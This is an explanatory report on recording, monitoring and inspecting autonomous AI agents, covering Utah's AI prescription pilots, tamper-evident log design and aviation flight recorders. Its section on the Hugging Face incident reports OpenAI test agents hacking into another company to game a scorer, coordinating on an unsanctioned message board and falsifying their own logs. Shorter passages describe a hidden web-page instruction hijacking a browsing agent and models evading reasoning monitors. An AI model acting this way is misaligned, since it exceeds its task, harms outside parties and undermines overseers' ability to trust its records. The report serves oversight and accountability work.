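# Logging and Inspection of Autonomous AI Agents in Aviation, Rail, Medicine and Other Safety-Critical Sectors

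## What it means to log, monitor and inspect an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by choosing and taking actions, such as calling software tools, without a person approving each one. Its log is an automatic, time-ordered record of what the system received, did and produced. Airlines, railways and hospitals have for decades recorded how their machines operate, and people in those sectors still argue over who may read the records. The argument now extends to agents because a few companies have started to give them work that used to require a licensed professional.

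The most concrete example is prescription renewal in Utah, where the state launched a trial with Doctronic, a telehealth company, on 6 January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the United States to let an AI system take part legally in renewal decisions. A patient whose refills have run out proves their identity online and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the photograph, matches the name and checks Surescripts, a national source of prescription data, for anything more recent. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and applies clinical guidelines to the answers. If a renewal looks appropriate, the order goes to the pharmacy, but a doctor takes over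 if the information conflicts or the case looks complicated.

A hospital could run an agent like this inside its own records system, but Utah has not reached that stage. The state has agreements with two large health systems for future pilots, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. Doctronic works from outside hospital records systems, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether the trial should require access to the patient's existing health record.

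Several parties have reason to see what Doctronic's software did. The patient takes the drug, and the pharmacist has to decide whether to dispense it. A doctor's name is on the order, though after the trial's first phase that doctor may not have looked at it before it went out. Doctronic needs to know where its software goes wrong, and the state needs to know whether to let the trial continue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title, requires Doctronic to log every decision point and keep it "available for review", without naming the reviewers. The terms are much clearer about the state's access than the patient's. Doctronic must send the Office monthly reports, but the state excused the software from a telehealth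 rule under which providers generate medical records and make them available to each patient. Privacy law still applies in full, so a patient may have another way to get the file.

### Four activities that share one file

People use "monitoring" for almost any way of looking at an agent's work. It helps to separate at least four activities, because different people do them and different events trigger them.

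Recording means creating the log. Software does this every time the agent runs, whether or not anything goes wrong, on the instructions of whoever built or runs the agent. A company can record everything and read none of it. An unread log is still somewhat useful because somebody can consult it after an accident, but it won't prevent the next bad renewal.

Monitoring is the continuous or regular review of logs or live activity to find problems, even when none is suspected. The organisation that runs the agent usually does it. Doctronic committed to having a language model check every patient interaction and doctors check prescription renewals. The doctors would check all renewals for the first 250 patients before the order reached the pharmacy, all renewals for the next 1,000 patients after it did, and 5 to 10% of renewals each month from then on. The check on the first 250 patients amounts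 to approval rather than monitoring, because the doctor can stop an order before it goes out, and software that needs approval for every order is hardly acting as an agent at that step.

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) divides the job further into capturing what agents do, detecting failures in the captured data, and having a person judge the flagged cases. Each part can fail while the others work. For example, when a detector flags a possible compliance violation by an agent that a bank uses to take on new clients, someone still has to decide whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory. That requires knowledge of banking as well as skill in reviewing alerts. Judging an agent's decisions about blood pressure drugs presumably requires medical knowledge too.

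The first results from Utah illustrate what monitoring can reveal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The software did not approve renewal in the other 28% of cases, and the doctors thought it was overly cautious in 31% of those. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz responded that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This is a sensible use of review data, but it makes the choice of reviewers important, and these doctors were Doctronic's own and reviewed a small sample. The state has since started an independent review.

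Inspection is the examination of records, systems or premises by a regulator or someone acting for it. It can be scheduled, random or prompted by a complaint, and it rests on a legal power or a contract rather than the operator's goodwill. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, state law requires the Office to audit each participant while its agreement is in force. A monthly report is a weaker check because the company compiles it. Doctronic's reports must give the numbers of accepted and denied requests, the rates at which doctors agreed, and redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. A regulator can use this information to spot trends, but it is probably not enough to verify the company's counts.

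About three months into the trial, the Office had received two such reports and had agreed with Doctronic to start with core safety figures and leave wider outcomes for later. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page on the trial, also mentions outside testers who deliberately attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities. Logs of ordinary use might never have revealed these, because most patients aren't trying to break the software. In Utah's newer pilots, for acne treatment and physical therapy, independent auditing firms and academic health organisations routinely read de-identified decision logs and stress-test the safeguards.

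A safety investigation is an official inquiry into an accident or incident, including a near miss. It aims to prevent a recurrence and does not assign blame. In aviation and rail, a standing body separate from the operator usually carries it out. The Utah scheme has only part of this. In the acne and physical therapy pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and every case then goes back to full review by a doctor. But when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains what happens after a patient is harmed, it discusses questions of liability, namely the prescriber of record, malpractice insurance and the patient's right to sue. The Doctronic agreement does not require an independent body to work out why the software approved the renewal and whether it would do so again.

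One file can serve all four activities, so people confuse them. But agreeing to one doesn't mean agreeing to the others. A doctor might be content for software to record that she overruled it, but object strongly if her employer ranked doctors by how often they overrule it.

### How an agent differs from conventional automation

Conventional automation follows steps that an engineer fixed in advance. An autopilot that holds an altitude, for example, responds to the same readings in much the same way each time. Engineers can test that behaviour before the aircraft flies, and after the flight they can explain much of what happened from a record of the settings, readings and control movements.

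An agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one. It calls tools, which in Doctronic's case include a prescription database and a link to the pharmacy. It may also hand part of the job to another agent. Doctronic's proposal describes a "multi-agent" system but doesn't explain how the agents divide the work. An agent may also behave differently on the same task, because a language model usually picks its words with some randomness, and one different word early on can lead to a different tool call later. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned Asian and Pacific regulators in September that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and changes in operating context or data quality. It also warned that engineers may struggle to specify these systems' behaviour fully through requirements, which is how they specify conventional software.

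AI agents have different degrees of autonomy. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, calls the Doctronic system an autonomous AI agent, but the system is tightly restricted. It verifies identity and prescription in a set order, can renew only the drugs on a list of about 190, and cannot start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It has discretion in its questioning and in its final judgement.

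An agent with a web browser can do much more. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a case in which an instruction hidden in a web page steered Comet, Perplexity's browsing agent, to a user's banking site to extract login details. The user's request and the agent's final answer would not explain such a failure. An investigator would also need the steps in between, including the page the agent read. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that limits on agents matter, but point out that limits without monitoring work only against failures that somebody predicted.

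### How much a person still supervises

EASA classifies aviation AI systems by how they relate to their users. Level 0, below the three levels relevant here, covers software that gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision.

- **Level 1, assistance:** the AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide.
- **Level 2, human-AI cooperation:** the system takes decisions or actions automatically, and a person oversees it.
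- **Level 3, advanced automation:** the system operates with limited or no intervention by a person in real time.

EASA drew up this scale for aviation, so it fits medicine only loosely, but it clarifies the Utah trial. The software is at Level 1 while a doctor authorises each renewal. Once it sends orders by itself and doctors review them later, it looks closer to Level 3, because a review after the order has gone is not intervention in real time. There is also a case for Level 2, since a pharmacist can still refer an order back to a doctor.

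Logs matter more as the level of automation rises. At Level 1, an investigator can ask the person who saw the system's recommendation about it, but at Level 3 the log may be the only evidence. A system's assigned level can also overstate how well people supervise it. EASA cautions that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, working alerts and a way to override the system and recover.

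### Where such systems are in use

Very little of this is routine yet. In medicine, the Utah pilots are trials in a single state, and their supervision loosens in stages. Fierce Healthcare reported in August 2026 that Doctronic was still in its first phase, with doctors in the loop. The Office has since made the next phase harder to reach. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the Office's approval. It isn't entirely clear what the next phase will involve. The signed text requires doctors to check every renewal for 1,000 patients after the fact, whereas Fierce Healthcare described a 10% sample.

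Nolla Health, a New York company, went further on 5 October 2026, when its app began writing first-time prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) lists the limits: eight topical medicines, advance checks for the first 100 patients, weekly checks after the fact for the next 400, then monthly spot-checks of at least 10%. Utah has also approved August AI, which would renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness, which would plan pelvic floor therapy. The federal Food and Drug Administration had authorised no AI chatbot as of July, a spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer for *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

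Aviation is further behind on autonomy. EASA says AI is "being explored" to help aircrew and air traffic controllers, predict maintenance needs and analyse safety data. Its first AI rules, which are still a proposal, cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. Its concept paper, which is guidance rather than law, added Level 3 only in June 2026. AVweb reported that one prize finalist at an EASA conference in September was a system that helps crews compare options in the cockpit, and its maker stressed that the pilot still makes the decisions. Air taxis with no pilot on board remain a prospect. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong proposes that such aircraft record what information they received, which alternatives they considered and why they chose one.

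Rail is useful here for its long experience of recording trains and drivers. Driverless metro trains have carried passengers for decades, but they run on conventional automation under fixed signalling rules, so their safety record is weak evidence about agents.

Agents are spreading faster in office work. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65%. They also mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

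### Who has a stake

Patients and the public bear the harm when an agent makes a mistake, and the log may hold their most private information. Operators want to find faults early without paying to store and read everything. Developers want data to improve their systems, but have reasons to keep competitors from seeing how those systems work. Workers can use the log to defend themselves if it shows that the software made the mistake, but it can also become a file on their performance. Regulators need evidence that doesn't come only from the company they regulate. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah was mostly "accepting the company's word on good faith".

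These interests have already come into conflict. The head of Utah's Medical Licensing Board says that he and his colleagues learned of the Doctronic trial from the news. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members wrote to the state calling for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state refused to suspend the trial, though it later dropped two drugs from the list and set up a joint working group with the board. Nolla, which applied to run the next pilot, met the board before it got approval, and a physician whom the board chooses will oversee the review of its prescriptions.

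Safety-critical sectors already routinely record, monitor and inspect their machines. The question is how far they can justify doing the same to AI agents, whose logs also describe patients and workers. The usual test is proportionality, which requires that monitoring serve a legitimate aim, be necessary for that aim, and intrude no more than the aim warrants. The answer could differ for each of the four activities, and could depend on whether the agent advises a doctor or acts alone.

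## What an agent's log records and how it is kept trustworthy

After an accident, investigators have to work out from the log what the agent did and what information it had. The log therefore has to record both, and investigators need some assurance that nobody has changed it since it was written.

There is no settled list of fields for an agent's log. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that it prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory or work that one agent hands to another. They drew on 23 experts to list what investigators would need after an attack on an agent. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action and have built software to record them. The two lists overlap a good deal.

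### A renewal that goes wrong

In an invented case, an agent like Utah's renews prescriptions without a doctor checking them first. A patient asks to renew lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, at 10 mg a day. His cardiologist cut the dose to 5 mg three weeks ago, and the national prescription database shows the change. The agent orders 10 mg anyway, and a few days later the patient faints on the stairs. The log might contain six entries.

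| Entry | Event | Details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Patient requests lisinopril 10 mg; identity check passed; versions of the model, prompt and clinical guidelines |
| 2 | Tool call | Query to the prescription database for this patient, past 12 months; company's credential, patient's consent |
| 3 | Tool result | Lisinopril 5 mg, issued 14 September, replaces 10 mg |
| 4 | Delegation | Second agent asks the screening questions and returns "no side effects, no new medicines" |
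| 5 | Approval | Renewal rules, version 12: pass; doctor's approval: not required |
| 6 | Tool call and outcome | Order for lisinopril 10 mg, 90 tablets; pharmacy accepts |

If the company had kept only the input and the output, investigators would have a request for 10 mg and an order for 10 mg. At least three explanations would fit: the agent never queried the database, the database returned the old dose, or the agent received the new dose and disregarded it. Investigators can tell from entry 3 which explanation is correct, which matters because each calls for a different repair and the second puts the fault with a different organisation.

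### What each field is for

The instruction field records what the agent was asked to do. It should include both the operator's standing instructions and the user's request, because the two can conflict. It should also give the source of each instruction, because some may come from a web page, as in the Comet case.

The version field identifies the system that acted. This is hard because the same model can behave differently with a new prompt or randomness setting. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a hospital that notices delayed follow-up of abnormal test results among patients whose doctors used an AI note-writing assistant. Reviewers would need to know which version and prompt templates were active at each visit. In many organisations, those details are spread across vendor documents, configuration files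 and emails.

The context field records the input the model had when it acted: instructions, retrieved documents, earlier tool results and anything it read from memory. Pustozerova and colleagues consider this even more important than the model's reasoning, because text that an attacker has manipulated may exist only briefly, before or during the run. They want the full context kept in tamper-proof storage. Agent Flight Recorder records the sources of retrieved material and a digital fingerprint of the content. The fingerprint can confirm that a document is the one the agent read, but it can't be used to recover the document if the web page has since changed.

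Tool calls show what the agent tried to do, and their parameters can change what a call means. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that every destructive command sent to a cloud service carried the parameter "DryRun=True", which makes the service simulate the command without carrying it out. A log without the parameters would have made these simulations look like real attempts at destruction.

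Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, because intermediate software may block or alter the action. They specify that the tool result field should hold the observable effect, such as what came back or what changed, and not the agent's interpretation of it. In the lisinopril case, if the agent had logged the database's reply as "prescription confirmed", investigators would have had no record of what the database returned.

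The authority field records whose permission the agent was using. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish five layers through which permission can pass: the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. A pharmacy that receives an order with a valid company credential can tell which company sent it, but not whether the patient asked for the drug. Surapani and colleagues therefore track who passed authority to whom separately from where information came from. A malicious instruction in a web page, for example, reaches the agent as information, but nobody with authority over the task issued it. If the agent acts on it, an investigator who has only the credential would see a properly authorised action.

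Approval records show whether a person agreed and to what. Agent Flight Recorder stores the approver's identity, the time and the prompt that the approver saw. If that prompt was "Renew lisinopril 10 mg?" with no mention of the lower dose, a doctor's approval is weak evidence that anyone considered the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action. They also record automatic checks, such as the rules in entry 5, with their version numbers. Pustozerova and colleagues add that investigators need to know how much autonomy the agent actually had as well as how much its designers intended, since the two may differ from one action to the next.

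When one agent hands work to another, the log should show which agent assigned the task, which agent received it, and what limits applied. In the example, the second agent might have left out the question about recent dose changes, or the first agent might never have told it to ask. An investigator could tell which happened if the second agent's log referred to the entry that started the task.

The outcome field is the hardest to fill because an agent's log usually ends with the last tool's reply. Here, that reply was the pharmacy's acceptance of the order. The patient's fall is in a hospital's records, so someone has to check those records to connect the fall to the order.

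Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the automatic check that had applied to it. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct entry. They concede that plain text logging is a weak comparison, and that results might differ with real investigators and incidents.

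### The hash chain

A log with all these fields can still be edited, and the company it would embarrass often controls it. If an employee changed entry 3 to read "lisinopril 10 mg, no later change", the fault would appear to lie with the database. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable, usually with a hash chain.

A hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash. A change of one character gives an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same one. For each entry, the logging software computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

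h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

Here H is the hash function, e(i) is entry number i, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0), so h(3) depends on entries 1 to 3, and h(6) depends on all six.

To check the log, an auditor recomputes every hash from the start. After the employee's edit, the recomputed h(3) doesn't match the stored one. The employee could replace the stored h(3), but the software computed h(4) from the old h(3), so the mismatch would move to entry 4. To hide the edit, the employee would have to recompute every hash from entry 3 to entry 6, which would change h(6). Anyone who wrote down the original h(6) could then see that the log has changed.

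The hash chain doesn't help unless someone outside the company has recorded its final hash. Whoever controls the log can rewrite all six entries in a fraction of a second and produce a new, consistent chain. Deleting the end of the log is even easier. Removing entries 5 and 6 leaves four hashes that still match, and the session appears to have stopped before any order went out. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this seems too strong, because it holds only if the auditor already knows where the log should end.

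The chain also can't reveal an event that the logging software never recorded. If the agent can send an order to the pharmacy by a route that bypasses that software, the order creates no entry, so the chain shows no gap.

### Signing keys, separate copies and outside anchors

One remedy is to sign each hash. A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a secret key approved a particular value. If the key is on the same server as the log, whoever rewrites the log can also sign the new version, so the key should be kept in separate hardware or by another organisation. The signer also must not sign a second version of the same entry, and it should count the entries it has signed. Without that count, someone could delete the end of the log and the remaining entries would still pass the check.

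A signed entry can still be false, because an intruder who takes over the agent's server can send false entries to the signer from then on. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey explained in 1999 that after a complete takeover, a log can protect only the entries made before it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit.

A hash can show that a log entry has changed, but not what it originally contained. To recover the original, investigators need a separate copy, stored where the company can add entries but can't overwrite them. The agent's server has to send entries there promptly, because an intruder who breaks into the server can delete any that haven't been sent.

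Anchoring means giving the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. In the prescription example, the company could send the state each day's final hash, which is 64 characters long and reveals practically nothing about any patient. Once the state has it, the company can't rewrite that day's log or cut off its ending without causing a mismatch. Only entries made since the last anchor could still be altered undetected.

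None of these measures catches an order that never entered the log. To find one, an auditor would need a second source, and the simplest is probably the pharmacy's own list of orders. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using special hardware that can prove to outsiders that the software connecting the agent to its tools ran unmodified. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they haven't built it.

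### What the Agent Flight Recorder tests found

Agent Flight Recorder describes software that chains log entries and groups them into batches, typically of 100. The software combines the hashes of each batch in a Merkle tree, which produces a single value for the whole batch and a short proof that any one entry belongs to it. For a batch of 100, the proof needs only seven hashes. The software then links each batch value to the previous one and posts the result to a public blockchain, where nobody can change it unnoticed.

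The contents of each entry are encrypted with a separate key and stored off the blockchain. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can be given the keys to those three entries and read nothing else. However, if a court compels the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, the court can read every entry in it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 entries at ten positions and checked which layer of the design exposed the change.

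| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different histories to different readers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means nine positions out of ten. The chain missed the final entry because no later entry held its hash. The last row shows why anchoring matters. Without a public reference point, a company could give its regulator one internally consistent log and a patient's lawyer a different one, and neither could tell.

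These results are encouraging, but 100% here means ten out of ten in a single run, against attacks the designers chose. The results also don't cover every deletion. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that detecting whether the end of a log has been cut off after an intruder has taken over requires a copy on another machine. They also say completeness was not a goal. If someone suppresses an event before it reaches the recorder, the log alone won't reveal it.

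The measured overhead was small. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds at the median and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost a projected $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves at most 100 seconds of entries unanchored. Most of these tests used small synthetic events, so an operator that stores the model's full context would need far more space.

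A prescription agent may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a trusted timestamping service may be cheaper where the parties can agree on one in advance. A regulator and the company it supervises should usually be able to agree on one. The study did not test these alternatives against the blockchain.

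The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose records how an organisation chose a model, what data it used to adapt the model, how the model performed in tests, who approved the release and what has changed since. Their software puts human decisions, such as an approval or a temporary exception to a safety rule, into the same hash chain as the technical events. For ordinary requests, the design can store hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs with stricter access.

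In the lisinopril case, Agent Flight Recorder would show that the database returned 5 mg and the agent ordered 10 mg. The audit trail might show that an engineer changed the prompt two days earlier, and that the manager who approved the change had no test results for patients whose dose had recently changed. Investigators would want both records. Ojewale and colleagues say their software is easy to install, but they report no measurements of speed or detection. They also say that a trail shows the order of events but doesn't prove that one caused another.

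### Whether to trust a reasoning trace

Even a perfect record of the six entries wouldn't explain why the agent ordered 10 mg after it had received 5 mg. The reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do, might include an explanation such as "The label shows 10 mg and the patient confirms it, so renew at 10 mg." This could be the real reason, or a plausible justification that had little to do with the decision.

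Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which Ojewale and colleagues cite, that a model's explanation can omit something that influenced its answer. They gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. An investigator who had only the explanations would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

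Researchers disagree about whether to log reasoning traces. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave them out, arguing that traces vary between models and versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a model's provider may forbid customers to log them. Pustozerova and colleagues want to keep all of the reasoning text, partly because it can reveal attacks that manipulate the reasoning itself. The case for keeping traces seems stronger because investigators can't use a trace that was never stored, provided that they treat it as a lead to check against the actions and tool results.

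Traces may also become less useful as models improve. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its earlier models' reasoning. The evidence so far comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

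### Reruns and records in several hands

Engineers can often reproduce a fault in conventional automation by feeding the recorded inputs back into the system. This is less reliable with an agent because its model has some randomness, the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model by the time of the investigation, and the database will have newer entries. Running the lisinopril case a hundred times could still show how often the agent makes this mistake, but it wouldn't show what happened in the original incident.

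Testing the components separately may not help either. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an incident can arise from how components interact during a run, even when each one works as expected.

Several parties are also likely to hold the records. For the lisinopril order, the telehealth company has the agent's log, the model's provider may have its own record of the requests, and the database and the pharmacy each have theirs. Their clocks may disagree, and none of the companies is eager to share everything. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish a signed reference to its own entry, with a few non-sensitive details such as the model version. An auditor could then confirm that the entries belong together without reading anyone's confidential data. This works only if the companies agree on common identifiers before an accident. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources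 and found few documented systems in which a person's authority could reliably be traced through to every consequential action.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows these limits in practice. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI, which had been running its agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, held the other half of the record. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) indicates that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that both companies were investigating the same incident.

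Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on a computing environment that the agents had used. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the attack's purpose was to steal the solutions to the exercises, which the company explicitly called an inference.

Outside investigators with access to the agents' reasoning reached a different view. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had been given exercises that were impossible by mistake and had already realised this, so an answer key was of limited use to them. Better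 protection for the answers would therefore do little about a motive that comes from impossible exercises.

METR's account relies on reasoning traces, so it could be wrong too. But in many of those traces the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and openly discussed how to cheat. A trace in which an agent admits misconduct is probably better evidence than one in which it gives an innocent explanation. The investigators could also compare the traces with what the agents did and what they wrote to each other.

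About 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI supplied a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. From these, METR established the order of the main events and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. It could also trace how agents delegated work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

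To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check mattered because the choice of records had already shaped the findings. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and METR significantly revised its report after it received a much broader set.

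The transcripts lacked even the times of individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the times and tested its method against 20 exact times. METR also never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

The agents themselves caused other gaps. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had made the log show something other than what ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have prevented this, because it only reveals changes made after an entry is written, and these entries were false from the start. The recorder has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. The copy of the message board may also have been altered, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, when the agents probably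 already had enough access to edit or delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially changed the board.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, so METR couldn't rerun the model to see how it would behave with different instructions or with exercises it could solve.

Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. METR says people could not have analyzed them by hand in the time available, so it left most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced over a thousand pages. One missed a large part of the data, another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and a third described an act of deception without making clear that it was deceptive. All of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack,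 and METR says it might not have noticed if the model had lied.

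## Aviation: flight recorders, routine data monitoring and AI systems

Airline accident investigators usually start with a better record than METR had at OpenAI. Large aeroplanes must carry recorders that are built to survive a crash and are separate from the systems they record. The law also limits who may use the recordings and for what purposes, which helps explain why pilots accept being recorded in the cockpit.

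### Three layers of recording

The flight data recorder stores readings such as airspeed, altitude and control positions, while the cockpit voice recorder stores sound. Flight data monitoring is an airline's routine analysis of data from ordinary flights to find hazards before they cause an accident.

| Layer | What it captures | How long the data last | Who uses the data, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
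| Flight data recorder | Readings from the aircraft and its controls | At least 25 hours | Safety investigators after an accident or incident; the airline for maintenance |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech, radio calls, alarms and other sounds | 2 hours on older aircraft, 25 on newer ones | Safety investigators; under UK and EU rules, the airline if the crew consents |
| Flight data monitoring | Readings from everyday flights | No fixed period; trends need data from many flights | The airline's safety staff, to spot hazards |

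The US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) describes how investigators use cockpit voice recordings. The recorder's main microphone is usually on the overhead panel between the two pilots. Investigators can work out engine speed, system failures and the time of certain events from engine noise, stall warnings, clicks and pops. They can also listen for signs of fatigue, distraction or a heavy workload, which are difficult to detect from airspeed and altitude data.

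Flight data monitoring usually relies on a quick access recorder, which doesn't have to survive a crash. Software searches the data for events such as an approach that was too fast or steep, and analysts look for patterns across many flights. EASA explains in Issue 02 of its AI concept paper (March 2024) that some categories of large aeroplane must have a monitoring programme. The airline has to make it part of its safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and control risks.

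It is hard to say how many accidents this monitoring has prevented, and EASA gives no estimate in its description. Airline accidents are so rare that one airline's record before and after it started a programme would prove little, and the airline might also have changed its training in the same year. A better test would be to count one hazard, such as unstable approaches, before and after an airline acted on its data, and compare the change with that at similar airlines. Someone would still have to estimate how many accidents the improvement had avoided. There is still a case for monitoring without that estimate, because an airline that doesn't monitor its flights learns mainly about the problems that crews choose to report.

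### The missing audio from Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what each recorder held.

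The flight data recorder yielded about 68 hours of data. The quick access recorder yielded about 32 hours, covering the accident flight and the eight before it. The voice recorder was undamaged, but it had nothing from the flight, as NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said at a news conference (Los Angeles Times, 2024). It had kept running on the ground, and its two-hour memory had overwritten everything before 18:31, about 80 minutes after the blowout. The airline's manual told crews to cut power to the recorder after an accident if they could, but nobody did so in time.

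The audio almost certainly wouldn't have changed the finding on the main cause. Boeing's factory workers had removed four bolts to open the panel, then closed it without putting them back. Boeing's procedures required a removal record for this work, but nobody created one, and none of the workers said they knew who had opened the panel. That removal record was the most important missing evidence, and no improvement to the aircraft's recorders would have supplied it.

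The missing audio mattered more for investigating the emergency itself. The captain and a flight attendant couldn't communicate over the interphone despite several attempts. The aircraft was very loud, but the NTSB couldn't determine whether anything else had contributed. The audio might have shown whether the problem was with the equipment or with procedures or training, which would call for different remedies.

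Audio of a near miss is especially likely to be overwritten because the aircraft lands safely and often flies again. The NTSB lists 22 investigations between June 2019 and February 2025 that were hampered by overwritten recordings. Ten involved runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be, and in three of those the NTSB heard about the event late. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. They descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft on the taxiway before climbing away. By the time airline officials learned how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach, so investigators had no direct evidence of how the crew had made their decisions.

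A recording has to last at least until somebody realises it matters, which for an AI agent could take much longer than a day. In the invented lisinopril case, the patient fainted several days after the order. By then, even a 25-hour recorder would have overwritten the evidence.

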